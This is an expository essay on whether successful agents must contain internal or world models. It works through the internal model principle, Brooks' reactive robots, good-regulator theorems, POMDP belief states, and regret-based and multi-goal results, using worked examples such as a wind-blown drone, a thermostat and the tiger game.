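Both controllers illustrate a general result. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved it for linear systems, in which effects add up and scale as they do in the drone's equation. (Their 1976 paper, *The internal model principle of control theory*, is the one usually cited.) They assumed that the disturbances come from a known class, such as constants or sine waves of a given frequency, and required regulation to remain perfect under small changes in the plant (the system being controlled). They showed that any controller that achieves this must use feedback of the quantity it regulates and must contain, within the feedback loop, a model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances.

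The requirement to survive small changes matters. A drone with a wind gauge could hold zero error with no memory, by the rule u = −0.5x − d. But suppose its motors weaken, so that each push moves it only 80% as far. Half a metre of error then remains. Under integral control, the total grows from 10 to 12.5 and the error returns to zero. (The stored term 0.1z is now 1.25, which is the push needed to cancel the wind and no longer equals the wind itself. To read the wind from z, an observer has to know how strong the motors are.)

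Wonham's 2018 version drops the linear equations and uses only sets of states and rules for moving between them. He calls the source of the disturbances the exosystem. He assumes that the exosystem's state eventually determines the states of the controller and plant, and that regulation is then perfect. The argument depends mainly on two further assumptions. The first, error feedback, is that while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The second, detectability, is that different exosystem states eventually produce different sequences of controller states.

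Wonham omits the proof, but its core is short. Once regulation is perfect, the controller's state is some function f of the exosystem's state e. At the next step the exosystem moves to e′, so the controller must move to f(e′). By error feedback, the controller gets there by a rule g that uses only its own present state, which gives

g(f(e)) = f(e′).

Moving the exosystem forward and then applying f gives the same controller state as applying f first and then moving the controller forward with g. If f sent two exosystem states to the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence in both cases, which detectability rules out. So f is one-to-one, and the controller runs a faithful copy of the exosystem. For the drone in a constant wind, f multiplies by 10 and g leaves z unchanged.

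A reader of the LessWrong post *The internal model principle: a straightforward explanation* objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The post's author replied that this "sounds about right", and that the substance of Wonham's claim is that working controllers meet the assumptions. That seems fair. If a controller gets no input at zero error, then whatever keeps cancelling the wind has to run inside it, and the theorem is a formal statement of this. Wonham also has a second version in which he derives error feedback, instead of assuming it, from the requirement that regulation stay perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the system.

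Even where the principle holds, it guarantees a model of the disturbance, not a dynamics model of the plant, because the guaranteed model does not include the effects of the controller's own actions. The integral controller works for any motor strength above zero and below about 4.4 times the nominal one. An observer who knows that it works can therefore infer that the motors push in the right direction and are not far too strong, which amounts to a very loose implicit model of the plant.

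The principle also doesn't cover approximate regulation. If the customer doesn't mind parcels landing 2 metres away, u = −0.5x is good enough, and it stores nothing. A tolerance of 10 centimetres would rule out every proportional rule in this example, so demanding more accuracy can favour controllers with memory. But the theorem applies only when the error is exactly zero, which real controllers seldom achieve. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that if there is noise and the target has a margin for error, the controller must keep reacting to stay within the margin. It then never runs on its own, and the error-feedback assumption fails. Evolution and training mostly reward being close enough, so the failure to cover approximate regulation is a serious gap in the principle as a selection theorem.

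### A Bayesian reading, and some rocks

Cognitive scientists often use "internal model" in what sounds like quite a different sense, to mean a set of beliefs that a brain updates as evidence comes in. Baltieri and colleagues asked whether the two ideas are formally connected. They first rebuilt the internal model principle from four assumptions: the environment runs by itself, while controller and plant affect each other; regulation succeeds from any starting point; the controller runs on its own once the system is on target; and each environment state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They call the last assumption hard to motivate, and it is easy to break, for example if the drone can hover over the doorstep in the same wind facing either north or south.

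Without that assumption, they still prove that the controller models the whole regulated system, including the plant and the controller itself, but in a weaker sense. "Models" now means only that the states of the whole system can be grouped, with one group for each controller state, so that the system moves between groups as the controller moves between its states. Without detectability, a controller with a single unchanging state meets this definition.

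The Bayesian interpretation reads this correspondence backwards, so that each controller state stands for the belief that the environment is in one of the states in the matching group. These beliefs list possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the beliefs change over time as they would for a reasoner doing Bayesian filtering, which means tracking a hidden quantity that may change. For the drone, z = 10 stands for the belief that the wind is 1, and this belief stays the same at the next step.

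So there is a formal connection, but it is to an unusual reasoner. The controller runs on its own, so the reasoner's belief changes by its own rule and observations don't affect it. The theorem doesn't cover the dozen or so steps in which z climbs from 0 to around 10, when the controller is picking up information about the wind.

*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025), a LessWrong post that assesses the principle as a possible selection theorem, raises a related objection. A clock in Aberystwyth and a clock in Brighton satisfy the conditions if both keep good time, since each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other. Each clock therefore "models" the other, even though hitting the Brighton clock with a hammer wouldn't affect the one in Aberystwyth. In practice, the integral controller does respond to changes in the wind, since a rise from 1 to 2 makes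 errors reappear and drive z to 20. But the theorem's conditions don't require this response, or even require the controller to act on its environment.

The post also retells an example from the philosopher Imran Thobani. Waves at a beach alternate between high and low every hour. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock far up the beach, and if it is low, the rock ends up on the seabed. The rock stays where it lands, and because it is slightly radioactive, its decay shows how many hours have passed. The rock's position and radioactivity are together enough to tell whether the current wave is high or low, so the rock counts as a model of the sea under the principle's definition.

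Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, uses a bicycle's suspension spring as his main counterexample. The height of the ground under the front wheel determines the force on the spring, and the force determines its length, so each height gives a different length. He treats the spring as the controller and the terrain as the exosystem, and argues that the pair meets the definition although the spring has no internal model of the road. In his view, the definition leaves out prediction. He thinks a model should make predictions that represent things in the world, and the agent should be able to use them to guide its actions.

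The integral controller arguably passes Thobani's test in a small way. At each step, its push of −0.1z amounts to a forecast that the wind will stay the same, and the drone stays over the doorstep because that forecast is right. The problem is that the theorem doesn't distinguish this controller from a rock. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* also contrasts the theorem with those about sensing and regulation, because in this one the controller mirrors how the environment evolves but doesn't have to respond to it.

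### Leaving the information in the world

Wonham quotes Mark Twain's memoir of learning to pilot a riverboat, in which an older pilot tells Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one he sees. Rodney Brooks recommended the opposite approach for robots in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". He argued that engineers should connect sensing to action as directly as possible and have the robot sense the world whenever it needs information. They should build the robot in layers that each produce a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering.

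Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans in this way. One part drove the robot up to a can but sent the arm no signal that a can was in reach. The arm started to move when its own circuits detected that the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers. No part held a plan of the sequence. If someone put a can directly into the hand, the hand closed on it, and the robot carried on from there.

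Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, had made a similar case with imaginary machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels, with each sensor wired to the wheel on the opposite side, so that more light means more speed. When a lamp is on the left, the left sensor gets more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings towards the lamp. It homes in on lamps anywhere in the room, with no memory and no record of where any lamp is. (Immediate response suffices here, and later theorems exempt agents that care only about the next step for much the same reason.)

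Randall Beer's experiments show that selection can find such solutions unaided. In work published in 2003, an evolutionary algorithm tuned a small neural network to move an agent with seven distance sensors sideways beneath falling objects, catching circles and avoiding diamonds. The evolved agents scanned each object by moving back and forth under it before settling beneath it or moving away. Beer analysed this behaviour as the joint dynamics of network, body and object. Unlike Braitenberg's memoryless vehicle, the network had internal states, but the discrimination still depended on the agent's movement, and no single component produced it.

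In all these cases, the environment stores the information the controller needs. In the drone's equation, x is a running total of every push so far from the wind and the motors, so a controller that reads x gets the sum of that history without remembering any of it. Similarly, a delivery robot that can see the parcels still in its hold doesn't need a list of the ones it has delivered. When the present observation contains everything relevant to the next action, memory can't improve the choice, so a selection process won't favor controllers that have it.

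Delay breaks this arrangement. Suppose the drone's position readings arrive three steps late. The rule u = −0.5x, which was safe with fresh readings, now makes the drone swing in ever wider arcs because it keeps correcting errors that earlier pushes have already corrected. With the gentler rule u = −0.4x, the drone still settles, but the final error grows from 2 metres to 2.5. To respond as firmly as before, the controller has to store its last three pushes and add their effects to the delayed reading. This requires a small dynamics model of the plant to predict those effects, which integral control lacked. Otto Smith's predictive control of the 1950s, which Wonham lists among the early uses of an internal model, works in this way.

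An agent also cannot rely on the environment to store information when the relevant part is out of sight. If a cyclist has just passed behind a parked van, a robot's camera shows the same empty street as it would with no cyclist, but the robot should wait only if the cyclist is there. The drone over the doorstep had the same problem, because its sensor read 0 in every wind.

Irreversible mistakes are a third difficulty, because an agent has to survive an error to correct it. A robot that detects the edge of a quay only after its wheels have left it can't recover. A sensor pointed at the ground ahead solves this without any model. The problem is harder when the agent can't sense the danger directly. Thin ice can look like thick ice, and to tell them apart the agent has to infer the thickness from something like the past week's temperatures. Prediction still isn't strictly necessary, because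 evolution can produce an aversion to all ice, although an animal with that aversion will miss some useful crossings.

Chemotaxis, the way bacteria steer towards food and away from poisons, is a favourite example on Brooks's side, but it also partly supports the other side. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling to a random new heading. It has no map and is too small to reliably compare the concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of the last few seconds and tumbles less often when things are improving. The comparison needs a memory, which the cell keeps in chemical marks on its receptors. If the concentration settles at a new level, the marks adjust until the tumbling rate returns to normal, which biologists call perfect adaptation. They have modelled this as integral control, with the marks in the role of z. Baltieri and colleagues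 mention bacteria among the organisms whose adaptation researchers explain with the internal model principle.

Brooks might not object to a stored number. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes his later complaint that critics read him as advocating no representation at all. He objected to the kind of model that artificial intelligence researchers then took for granted, an objective description of the world with separate entities that the system identifies and tracks over time. The drone's running total and the bacterium's receptors are both far from being such a model.

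### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, who also developed the Bayesian reading, address these examples in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025). The paper describes Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby, then proves that every successful regulator can still be interpreted as having a model.

Virgo and colleagues assume much less than the internal model principle does. The agent has internal states, each of which determines an action. The environment responds and produces a sensor reading, which may reveal only part of the environment's state, and the reading moves the agent to its next internal state. Everything is deterministic and happens in discrete steps. An observer picks a good set, meaning the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good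 regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of combinations that the system never leaves once inside, which they call a regulating set. The agent needn't ever run on its own, and success can include a tolerance.

A simple example is a thermostat with two states, heating and off. The room warms by one degree per step while the thermostat is heating and otherwise cools by one degree. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "middle" at 20 and "warm" at 21 or above. A cold reading switches the heating on, a warm one switches it off, and a middle one changes nothing. The good set is every combination of thermostat state and temperature with a temperature from 19 to 21. The system then cycles through the four combinations that make up the regulating set: heating at 19, heating at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

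The observer now ascribes to each thermostat state the belief that the temperature is one of those that occur with it. Heating means "19 or 20", and off means "20 or 21". A reasoner who starts with the first belief and knows that the heating is on can conclude that the temperature will be 20 or 21 after one step. If the sensor then reads warm, it must be 21. The thermostat switches off, and its ascribed belief becomes "20 or 21", which is vaguer than the reasoner's conclusion but consistent with it. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting, provided that the new belief never excludes a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

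The general proof mostly restates the condition for regulation as a condition on beliefs. Staying in the regulating set means that if an environment state is paired with the agent's present state in that set, the next environment state is paired with the agent's next state. This is the same condition as consistent updating of the ascribed beliefs. Since the regulating set lies inside the good set, the agent also always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. The thermostat in the last section, which a control theorist offered as a device that models nothing, therefore does have a model in this sense. Its switch also carries information about the temperature, since over the cycle of four combinations, knowing whether the heating is on reduces uncertainty about the temperature from 1.5 bits to 1.

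But the ascribed beliefs depend on the observer's choices. Suppose another observer counts any temperature from 10 to 30 degrees as acceptable and chooses the largest regulating set. This observer would ascribe to the same thermostat the belief that the temperature is between 10 and 29 when it is heating, and between 11 and 30 when it is off. Virgo and colleagues say that an observer must decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set describes how it achieves that goal. They describe the model as part of a stance the observer takes, and say that it belongs to the observer as much as to the agent.

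Virgo and colleagues also accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state. If it holds the door, the theorem lets us ascribe a belief to it, but that belief never changes, however complicated the building is. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue, so the ascribed beliefs would follow what the detective knows. Many of the agents on Brooks's side of the argument fall between the two. Virgo and colleagues would like a way to strip out the trivial part of an interpretation, but they don't attempt one. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always begin by building a model.

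The theorem does not refute Brooks's main point, which was about what engineers need to put inside a robot, because it is compatible with their putting in no model. The ascribed model also doesn't count as an implicit dynamics model. An observer who extracts an implicit model learns about the environment from the agent, whereas an observer who ascribes this one must already know the environment's dynamics to find the regulating set. The agent's state supplies at most a state representation, such as the thermostat's half a bit.

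The theorem is a better answer to someone who thinks it makes no sense to say that reactive machines have beliefs. It defines those beliefs exactly and lets them vary more or less with the agent's state. But it sets no minimum on that variation, because it makes no assumption about how difficult the environment is. To guarantee richer beliefs, a theorem has to assume an environment in which something as simple as a doorstop would fail.

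## Why acting on hidden facts requires memory of a certain kind

An agent with one unchanging state fails when the fact it needs goes out of view before it has to act. When a cyclist passes behind a parked van, a robot will wait only if it has kept some information from two seconds earlier, when the cyclist was visible. How much it must keep depends on what it may have to decide. If it only ever chooses between waiting and driving on, it needs only one bit, which records whether anyone is behind the van. If it may also have to choose which side of the van to pass, it needs the direction the cyclist was heading. If it can't tell in advance which choice it will face, it has to keep enough information for both.

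The argument from control concerned information about the present state, which a controller could use immediately and then discard. We are more likely to learn something about what is inside an agent from the argument from memory, because it concerns information that the agent has to store.

### The belief state is enough

The standard setting for hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment moves between hidden states according to a transition function, and after each action the agent gets an observation that depends on the new state. Kaelbling et al. (1998) split an agent for such an environment into two parts. One part keeps a belief state, which gives a probability for each hidden state given everything observed so far. The other chooses actions using the belief state alone.

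After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. In one of their examples, an agent is somewhere in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different, while the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts out equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and doesn't see the goal. That makes square 1 less likely, because the agent can only be there if the move failed, and the belief becomes 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After another move east with no goal in sight, the probability of square 4 rises to about 0.74.

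The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail of the past could raise its expected reward. This classical result goes back to work in operations research such as Edward Sondik's 1971 thesis. It holds because the present belief determines the expected reward of each action, and the next belief depends only on the present one, the action and the new observation. Knowing only the most probable state would not be enough, since an agent that is lost may do better to stop and read a map than to act on its best guess.

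An agent built this way has much of what people mean by a world model. Its belief state is a state representation, and the formula for updating it uses the transition function, so the agent also has an explicit dynamics model. But the result shows only that some optimal agent has this design, and Kaelbling et al. describe other optimal agents that don't.

Their example is a game with two closed doors and a tiger behind one of them. Opening the tiger's door costs 100 and opening the other pays 10. Listening costs 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger placed at random. When play continues indefinitely and later rewards count for slightly less, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other, and then open the other door. An agent can follow this policy with a counter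 that goes up for a growl on the left and down for a growl on the right. It needs no probabilities and no transition function. (If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five, so a less reliable sensor calls for a larger memory.)

The counter holds the information needed to work out the probability that the tiger is on the left, although it doesn't calculate that probability. From a fresh start, its five settings correspond to the five beliefs that can occur, in which the probability is about 3%, 15%, 50%, 85% and 97%. An observer who knows how reliable the growls are can translate between the settings and the beliefs.

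An optimal agent doesn't always need all the information in a belief state. With only two steps left, every belief between about 0.39 and 0.61 has the same best plan, which is to listen now and listen again whatever the agent hears. To follow that plan, the agent doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.45 from one of 0.6. Any argument that agents *must* store something equivalent to a belief state therefore has to rule out cases like this one.

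### Storing evidence before knowing the question

In the "gooder regulator" theorem from *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the agent must store its evidence before it learns which decision it will face. Suppose a commuter hears a forecast in the evening that puts the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Getting wet is a loss of 1, and carrying an umbrella is a loss of c, which depends on how much else she has to carry. She learns c in the morning. If she leaves the umbrella at home, her expected loss is p, the chance of rain, so she should carry it when p is greater than c.

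| Chance of rain | Umbrella costs 0.4 | Umbrella costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | leave | leave |
| 0.5 | carry | leave |
| 0.8 | carry | carry |

If the cost is always 0.4, she needs to remember only "leave" or "carry" overnight. If it may be 0.4 or 0.6, all three rows differ, so she has to remember which of the three forecasts it was. If the forecasts are equally likely, the minimum she must store rises from 0.92 bits to 1.58 bits.

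In general, an agent first receives data X that bear on a hidden state S, and stores a summary M. Later it receives data Y, which select the decision problem, and it chooses an action R using only M and Y. In the simplest version Y carries no news about S. For the commuter, X is the forecast, S is tomorrow's weather and Y is the cost. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The agent's choices maximise expected utility.
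2. X arrives before Y, and the agent has to carry M from one to the other.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal choice allows.
4. The set of possible problems is rich enough that, for any two different posteriors P(S | X = x) that the evidence can produce, some problem y has different best actions under the two.

M is therefore equivalent to the posterior. Two pieces of evidence leave the agent with the same memory exactly when they give the same probabilities for S.

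Half of the proof shows that equal posteriors lead to equal memories. As in Wentworth's simpler repair, two pieces of evidence with the same posterior call for the same action, and here that holds in every problem y. A memory that separated them would store a distinction that never affects an action, and by the third condition the agent doesn't store it. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the optimal strategy is unique. If there are ties, the preference for minimal storage picks out strategies that don't vary needlessly.)

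The other half shows that different posteriors lead to different memories. If x and x′ give different posteriors, then by the fourth condition there is a problem y in which the best actions differ. Suppose the agent had the same memory after both x and x′. In problem y, M and Y would then be the same in both cases, so the agent would act the same way, and its action would be wrong in at least one case. That contradicts the first condition.

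This theorem goes further than the repairs to Conant and Ashby's theorem that showed only that a regulator is *equivalent* to one that uses a posterior. Here M must contain the posterior and the agent must consult M, so M meets the definition of an explicit model. But the theorem assumes a separate memory and establishes only what it contains. It also doesn't specify how M encodes the posterior. The commuter could put a green, yellow or red sticker on the door and act on it using a lookup table with six entries, one for each combination of colour and cost, without thinking about probabilities.

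What M models depends on what S is. If S is the weather, M is a state representation, which doesn't imply a model of the dynamics. If S includes something about how the environment works, such as whether a ramp holds the robot's weight, and the later problems depend on it, then M must also encode beliefs about the dynamics.

### What each condition contributes

Each of the four conditions excludes a simple way of getting by with less, or with something less like a model.

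The theorem applies only to optimal agents and has no version for approximately optimal ones. Suppose the three forecasts are equally likely, as are the two costs, and the commuter merges 0.5 with 0.8, carrying the umbrella after either forecast. This is the wrong choice only when the forecast was 0.5 and the cost turns out to be 0.6, and then she loses 0.1. Her average cost rises from about 0.383 to 0.4. A selection process that can't detect a difference of 4% would not favor the agent with three memories over her.

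If the information doesn't arrive in stages, the agent doesn't need to store the posterior. A commuter who already knows the cost when she hears the forecast can decide immediately and remember only the decision, or put the umbrella in her bag and remember nothing. If the forecast is still on the screen when she leaves, she can follow Brooks's strategy of leaving the information in the world and look at it then.

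If the agent isn't penalized for storing information, she can keep everything. She might record the whole broadcast, including the presenter's jokes, and wait until morning to decide what to do. The second half of the proof still holds, so forecasts that call for different actions give different recordings. But the first half fails, because two broadcasts with the same forecast and different jokes also give different recordings. The agent can work out the posterior from a recording, but the two aren't equivalent, and few people would call the recording a model of the weather.

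The richness condition fails when the problems are too few or too similar. If the only cost is 0.4, the agent never has to distinguish a forecast of 0.5 from one of 0.8. With k possible costs there are at most k + 1 different rows, so if the forecast could be any number between 0 and 1, no finite list of costs would be enough. Adding more costs also never requires the agent to remember the wind forecast, unless wind affects whether the umbrella is worth carrying.

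To the extent that later problems depend on some feature of the hidden state, an agent that does well on them has to keep information about that feature. A reader commented under Wentworth's post that it seemed to make a stronger claim provable: given plausible conditions, neural networks trained on complex open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. The theorem does not establish this, because trained networks are rarely exactly optimal and nothing in the theorem shows that a training process penalizes each stored bit or sets problems that separate every pair of posteriors. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but to make it exact, a theorem has to quantify how well the agent does.

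### Bets on what comes next

Nayebi proves results of this kind for POMDPs, using regret. They apply to agents that are imperfect on average and whose actions involve chance.

Nayebi first defines a test as a sequence of actions and a set of observations that might follow. For the robot by the van, a test might be "wait two seconds, and a cyclist appears". The agent bets on each test, reporting L if it bets that the event will happen and R if it bets that it won't. The report doesn't affect the environment. The test's actions then take place, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right.

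The tests concern observations rather than hidden states because two environments with different hidden workings can produce the same observations whatever the agent does. In that case, we could not tell from the agent's performance which one it is in. Nayebi therefore uses "predictive world model" for anything that is enough to determine the probabilities of the tests, such as the belief state.

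Suppose one side of a bet has probability ½ + g, where g is the margin. Betting on that side succeeds with probability ½ + g, and betting on the other with probability ½ − g. Always taking the worse side therefore has regret

c = 1 − (½ − g)/(½ + g) = 4g/(1 + 2g).

With a margin of 0.4, the better side wins 90% of the time and c is about 0.89. An agent that takes the worse side only some of the time has proportionally less regret.

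The first consequence is an upper limit on wrong bets. If an agent's average regret is 5% and half its bets have a margin of at least 0.4, it takes the worse side of those bets at most about 11% of the time (0.05 / (0.5 × 0.89)). Nayebi describes this as selection for an internal predictive mechanism. This result alone is close to a restatement of the assumption, since an agent with low average regret must usually take the better side of bets with large margins.

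The theorem about memory puts a lower bound on regret when an agent's memory merges histories that call for different predictions. Call the robot's history A if a cyclist has just gone behind the van and B if nobody has. The camera image is the same in both, but a cyclist will appear within two seconds with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. If the robot's memory merges A and B, the robot must report L with the same probability r after either one. L is the better side after A and the worse side after B, so the robot takes the worse side with probability 1 − r after A and r after B. Averaged over the two histories, it takes the worse side half the time whatever r is, so its regret is at least c/2, or 0.44.

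The general statement concerns a randomly drawn test and a randomly drawn pair of histories with the same last observation. Let q be the probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories and the test requires opposite bets on them, each with a margin of at least g. The agent's average regret over such draws is then at least q × c/2. With g = 0.4 and q = 0.5, this bound is about 0.22. For the same g, if the agent's average regret is 0.05, q is at most about 0.11.

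Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this one does not assume that the agent is optimal or that storing information is penalized, and its conclusion weakens gradually as performance gets worse. However, it only requires a memory to keep certain distinctions and does not rule out keeping others, so a robot that stored every frame its camera took would satisfy it. To show that two good agents must have equivalent memories, Nayebi, like Wentworth, has to assume that they store only the distinctions they need.

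### From the likelier side to the probability

A fair bet is like an umbrella problem in which the threshold for carrying the umbrella is always a 50% chance of rain. The agent must distinguish a 20% chance of rain from an 80% chance, but not 60% from 90%. Nayebi proves that asking about more events can't overcome this limitation, because there are two environments whose probabilities differ after a certain history even though every possible test has the same best bet in both.

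Even perfect betting may reveal only which of two possibilities is likelier. Suppose the only thing an agent doesn't know is whether a lamp behind a door is on, its next observation will settle the matter, and nothing changes after that. Every event it could bet on is then certain, impossible, exactly as likely as the lamp being on, or exactly as likely as the lamp being off. The best bets are therefore the same whether the lamp has a 0.6 or a 0.9 probability of being on.

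To recover the probability itself, an observer has to vary the odds. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between winning if the event happens and winning a lottery with a known probability λ. It should choose the event whenever the event's probability is above λ. Suppose the event has probability 0.72 and the observer offers ten lotteries, with λ at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent prefers the event to the first seven lotteries, so the observer estimates the probability at 0.7.

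For K evenly spaced thresholds and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of such estimates is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²).

With K = 1 and no regret, the bound is ¼, so the estimate may be off by as much as ½, as in the fair bet. Adding thresholds shrinks the second term quickly, but the first term is harder to reduce. With ten thresholds and an average regret of only 1%, the bound allows a typical error of 0.15.

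Slightly misjudging a probability barely reduces an agent's performance. An agent that acts as if the 0.72 were 0.82 chooses wrongly only at the threshold of 0.75, where it takes a 72% chance of winning over a 75% chance. Its regret on that bet is 4%, or 0.4% averaged over all ten bets. An observer can therefore recover precise probabilities only from an agent that performs extremely well, and selecting agents for performance puts little pressure on them to represent probabilities precisely.

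All these probabilities describe what the agent expects after one particular history. Nayebi also recovers rules for how the expectations change, which amount to a dynamics model expressed in observations. This requires the further assumption that, for some short list of core tests, the probability of making any given observation and then passing a core test is a fixed weighted sum of the core tests' present probabilities.

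The tiger game has this property while the agent is only listening. Take as core tests "listen and hear a growl on the left" and "listen and hear a growl on the right". At a fresh start the chance of a left growl is 0.5, and the chance of two in a row is 0.3725. After one left growl, these rise to 0.745 and 0.6175. An observer who has extracted these numbers from an agent's threshold bets can solve two equations for two weights, and gets

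P(left, then left) = 0.8725 × P(left) − 0.1275 × P(right).

The same rule holds after any other run of growls. With such a rule for every action, observation and core test, the observer can calculate the probability of any sequence of observations under any sequence of actions, without referring to the tiger. This model is implicit, because the observer solved for the rules and the agent may never have used them. The method requires the observer to put the agent through suitable histories. If the chosen histories led to nearly the same expectations, small errors in the extracted probabilities would become large errors in the weights. Nayebi expects the method to be practical mainly in restricted settings that an observer can reset.

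### Whether the bets assume the conclusion

A natural objection to these theorems is that they derive prediction only because they assume tasks that require it. In each task, the agent has to say which of two things will happen. An agent that does well has predicted well, so it seems unsurprising that it contains whatever prediction requires. Most agents that evolution or training produces have tasks such as finding food or delivering parcels, and never have to report anything.

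Many ordinary tasks resemble the bets in Nayebi's argument, and this is a better defence of the reporting device than the one Nayebi gives. Nayebi says the device loses no generality because any agent can commit itself internally to one of two incompatible plans before it acts, but this shows only that agents *could* take such bets. In the tiger game, nobody asks the player for a prediction, and its only rewards come from opening doors. Yet the sizes of the reward and the penalty mean that, on its last move, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. If the penalty were 20 instead of 100, the threshold would be about 63%. Because the threshold depends on the penalty, a player that learns the penalty only after it has finished listening faces a set of threshold bets when it decides whether to open a door.

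The objection also has less force against the memory theorem than against the limit on wrong bets. The memory theorem assumes that an agent succeeds at the bets and draws a conclusion about which histories its internal state can merge. An agent could in principle succeed without keeping two histories distinct in memory, for instance by reading the answer off its surroundings. The theorem excludes this only because the two histories end in the same observation.

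The rest of the objection is about which tasks an agent really faces. Nayebi accepts that what is necessary depends on the tasks, and that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Bets also test these distinctions unusually well, because the betting robot has to choose "cyclist" or "no cyclist". A delivery robot can instead wait two seconds at every parked van. It then loses only two seconds per van and needs no memory of cyclists. It could also creep forward until its camera can see whether a cyclist is behind the van. Whether selection would produce a memory of cyclists depends on how much those seconds matter and how often the robot meets a van with nobody behind it.

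## Why competence at many goals seems to require a model

A robot that drives only to the bakery needs to store one turn for each junction. If it must reach any address in a town with 100 junctions and an address at each, storing a separate turn for every junction and destination takes 10,000 turns. Customers may also ask for several stops in a row, or for whichever of two shops is likelier to be open. The possible orders are unlimited, but they all depend on the same facts about how the town responds to the robot's actions, so an agent that can serve any goal on request seems to need that information in some form. This argument is for a dynamics model from the start, whereas the arguments from control and memory led mainly to state representations.

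### What a single goal reveals

Harwood and colleagues calculated exactly how much an agent with one goal reveals about its environment. The environment has n states and m actions, and the agent sees the state and always takes the same action in the same state. Its goal is to collect reward, which can be any function of the state that isn't constant. An observer starts with a uniform prior, under which every possible list of next-state probabilities is equally likely for each state and action. Learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer n log₂ m bits of information about the transition function.

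The proof relies on counting the mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the effects of some actions turns any environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Environments where policies tie for best take up no volume, so learning the optimal policy narrows the possible environments to one of mⁿ equal regions. The result is the same whether the agent adds up reward over a fixed period, discounts later rewards or maximises the long-run average. It also holds for any prior that doesn't change when the actions are relabelled.

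With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy contains about 46 bits of information. The transition function has 1,900 free probabilities, because each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1, so the policy provides about one bit for every 41 probabilities. It specifies the best action in each state, but not what that action does or how much better it is than the others. Specifying every probability to the nearest hundredth would take roughly 7,000 bits, so an observer would need to see optimal policies for at least 150 different rewards.

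An observer who already expects "forward" to move the robot forward learns even less than 46 bits from seeing the policy, because they can guess part of it in advance. Harwood and colleagues show that, whatever the observer's prior, the policy gives at most n log₂ m bits on average. Their result covers only optimal policies that are deterministic and use no memory.

An agent with one goal can also succeed with predictions that leave out most of the world. Suppose the bakery robot stores the expected time to the bakery for every turn at every junction, and always takes the turn with the shortest time. If the church and the market are both six minutes from the bakery, the time stored for a turn doesn't show whether the turn leads to the church or the market. These predictions of value are all the robot needs to reach the bakery, but they don't help it if someone sends it to the church.

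In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to software agents that write machine-learning programs and keep the best one. Running a candidate program can take hours, so some of these agents ask a language model to predict how each candidate would do. Lee and colleagues instead trained a model to choose which of two programs would score higher, without predicting anything else about the run. After training on 5,000 pairs, it chose correctly on 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, against 53–62% for general-purpose language models acting as judges. Only the trained model had learned from the results of real runs, so the comparison isn't a clean test of direct choice against prediction.

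Lee and colleagues also give a more general mathematical argument. An agent computes a predicted run from information it already has, so relying on the prediction can't make its choices more accurate than the best direct choice, and can make them less accurate. In one of their examples, each run produces one bit that records success and ten bits that don't matter, and a crude model has to fit all eleven with a single number per program. The model assigns 0.16 to a program that succeeds 80% of the time and 0.85 to one that succeeds 30% of the time, so an agent using it always picks the worse program. They acknowledge that this doesn't show direct choice is easier for a network of a given size. But when the standard of success is fixed, an agent can choose as well as its information allows without predicting what will happen.

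### Goals in sequence

Richens and colleagues assume an agent that succeeds at many goals. Its environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the state. The agent can also reach any state from any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

A simple goal is a set of states, actions or combinations of the two that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the goal depth is the number of simple goals in it. A composite goal offers several sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, but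 it may do better to attempt the repair if engineers are hard to find.

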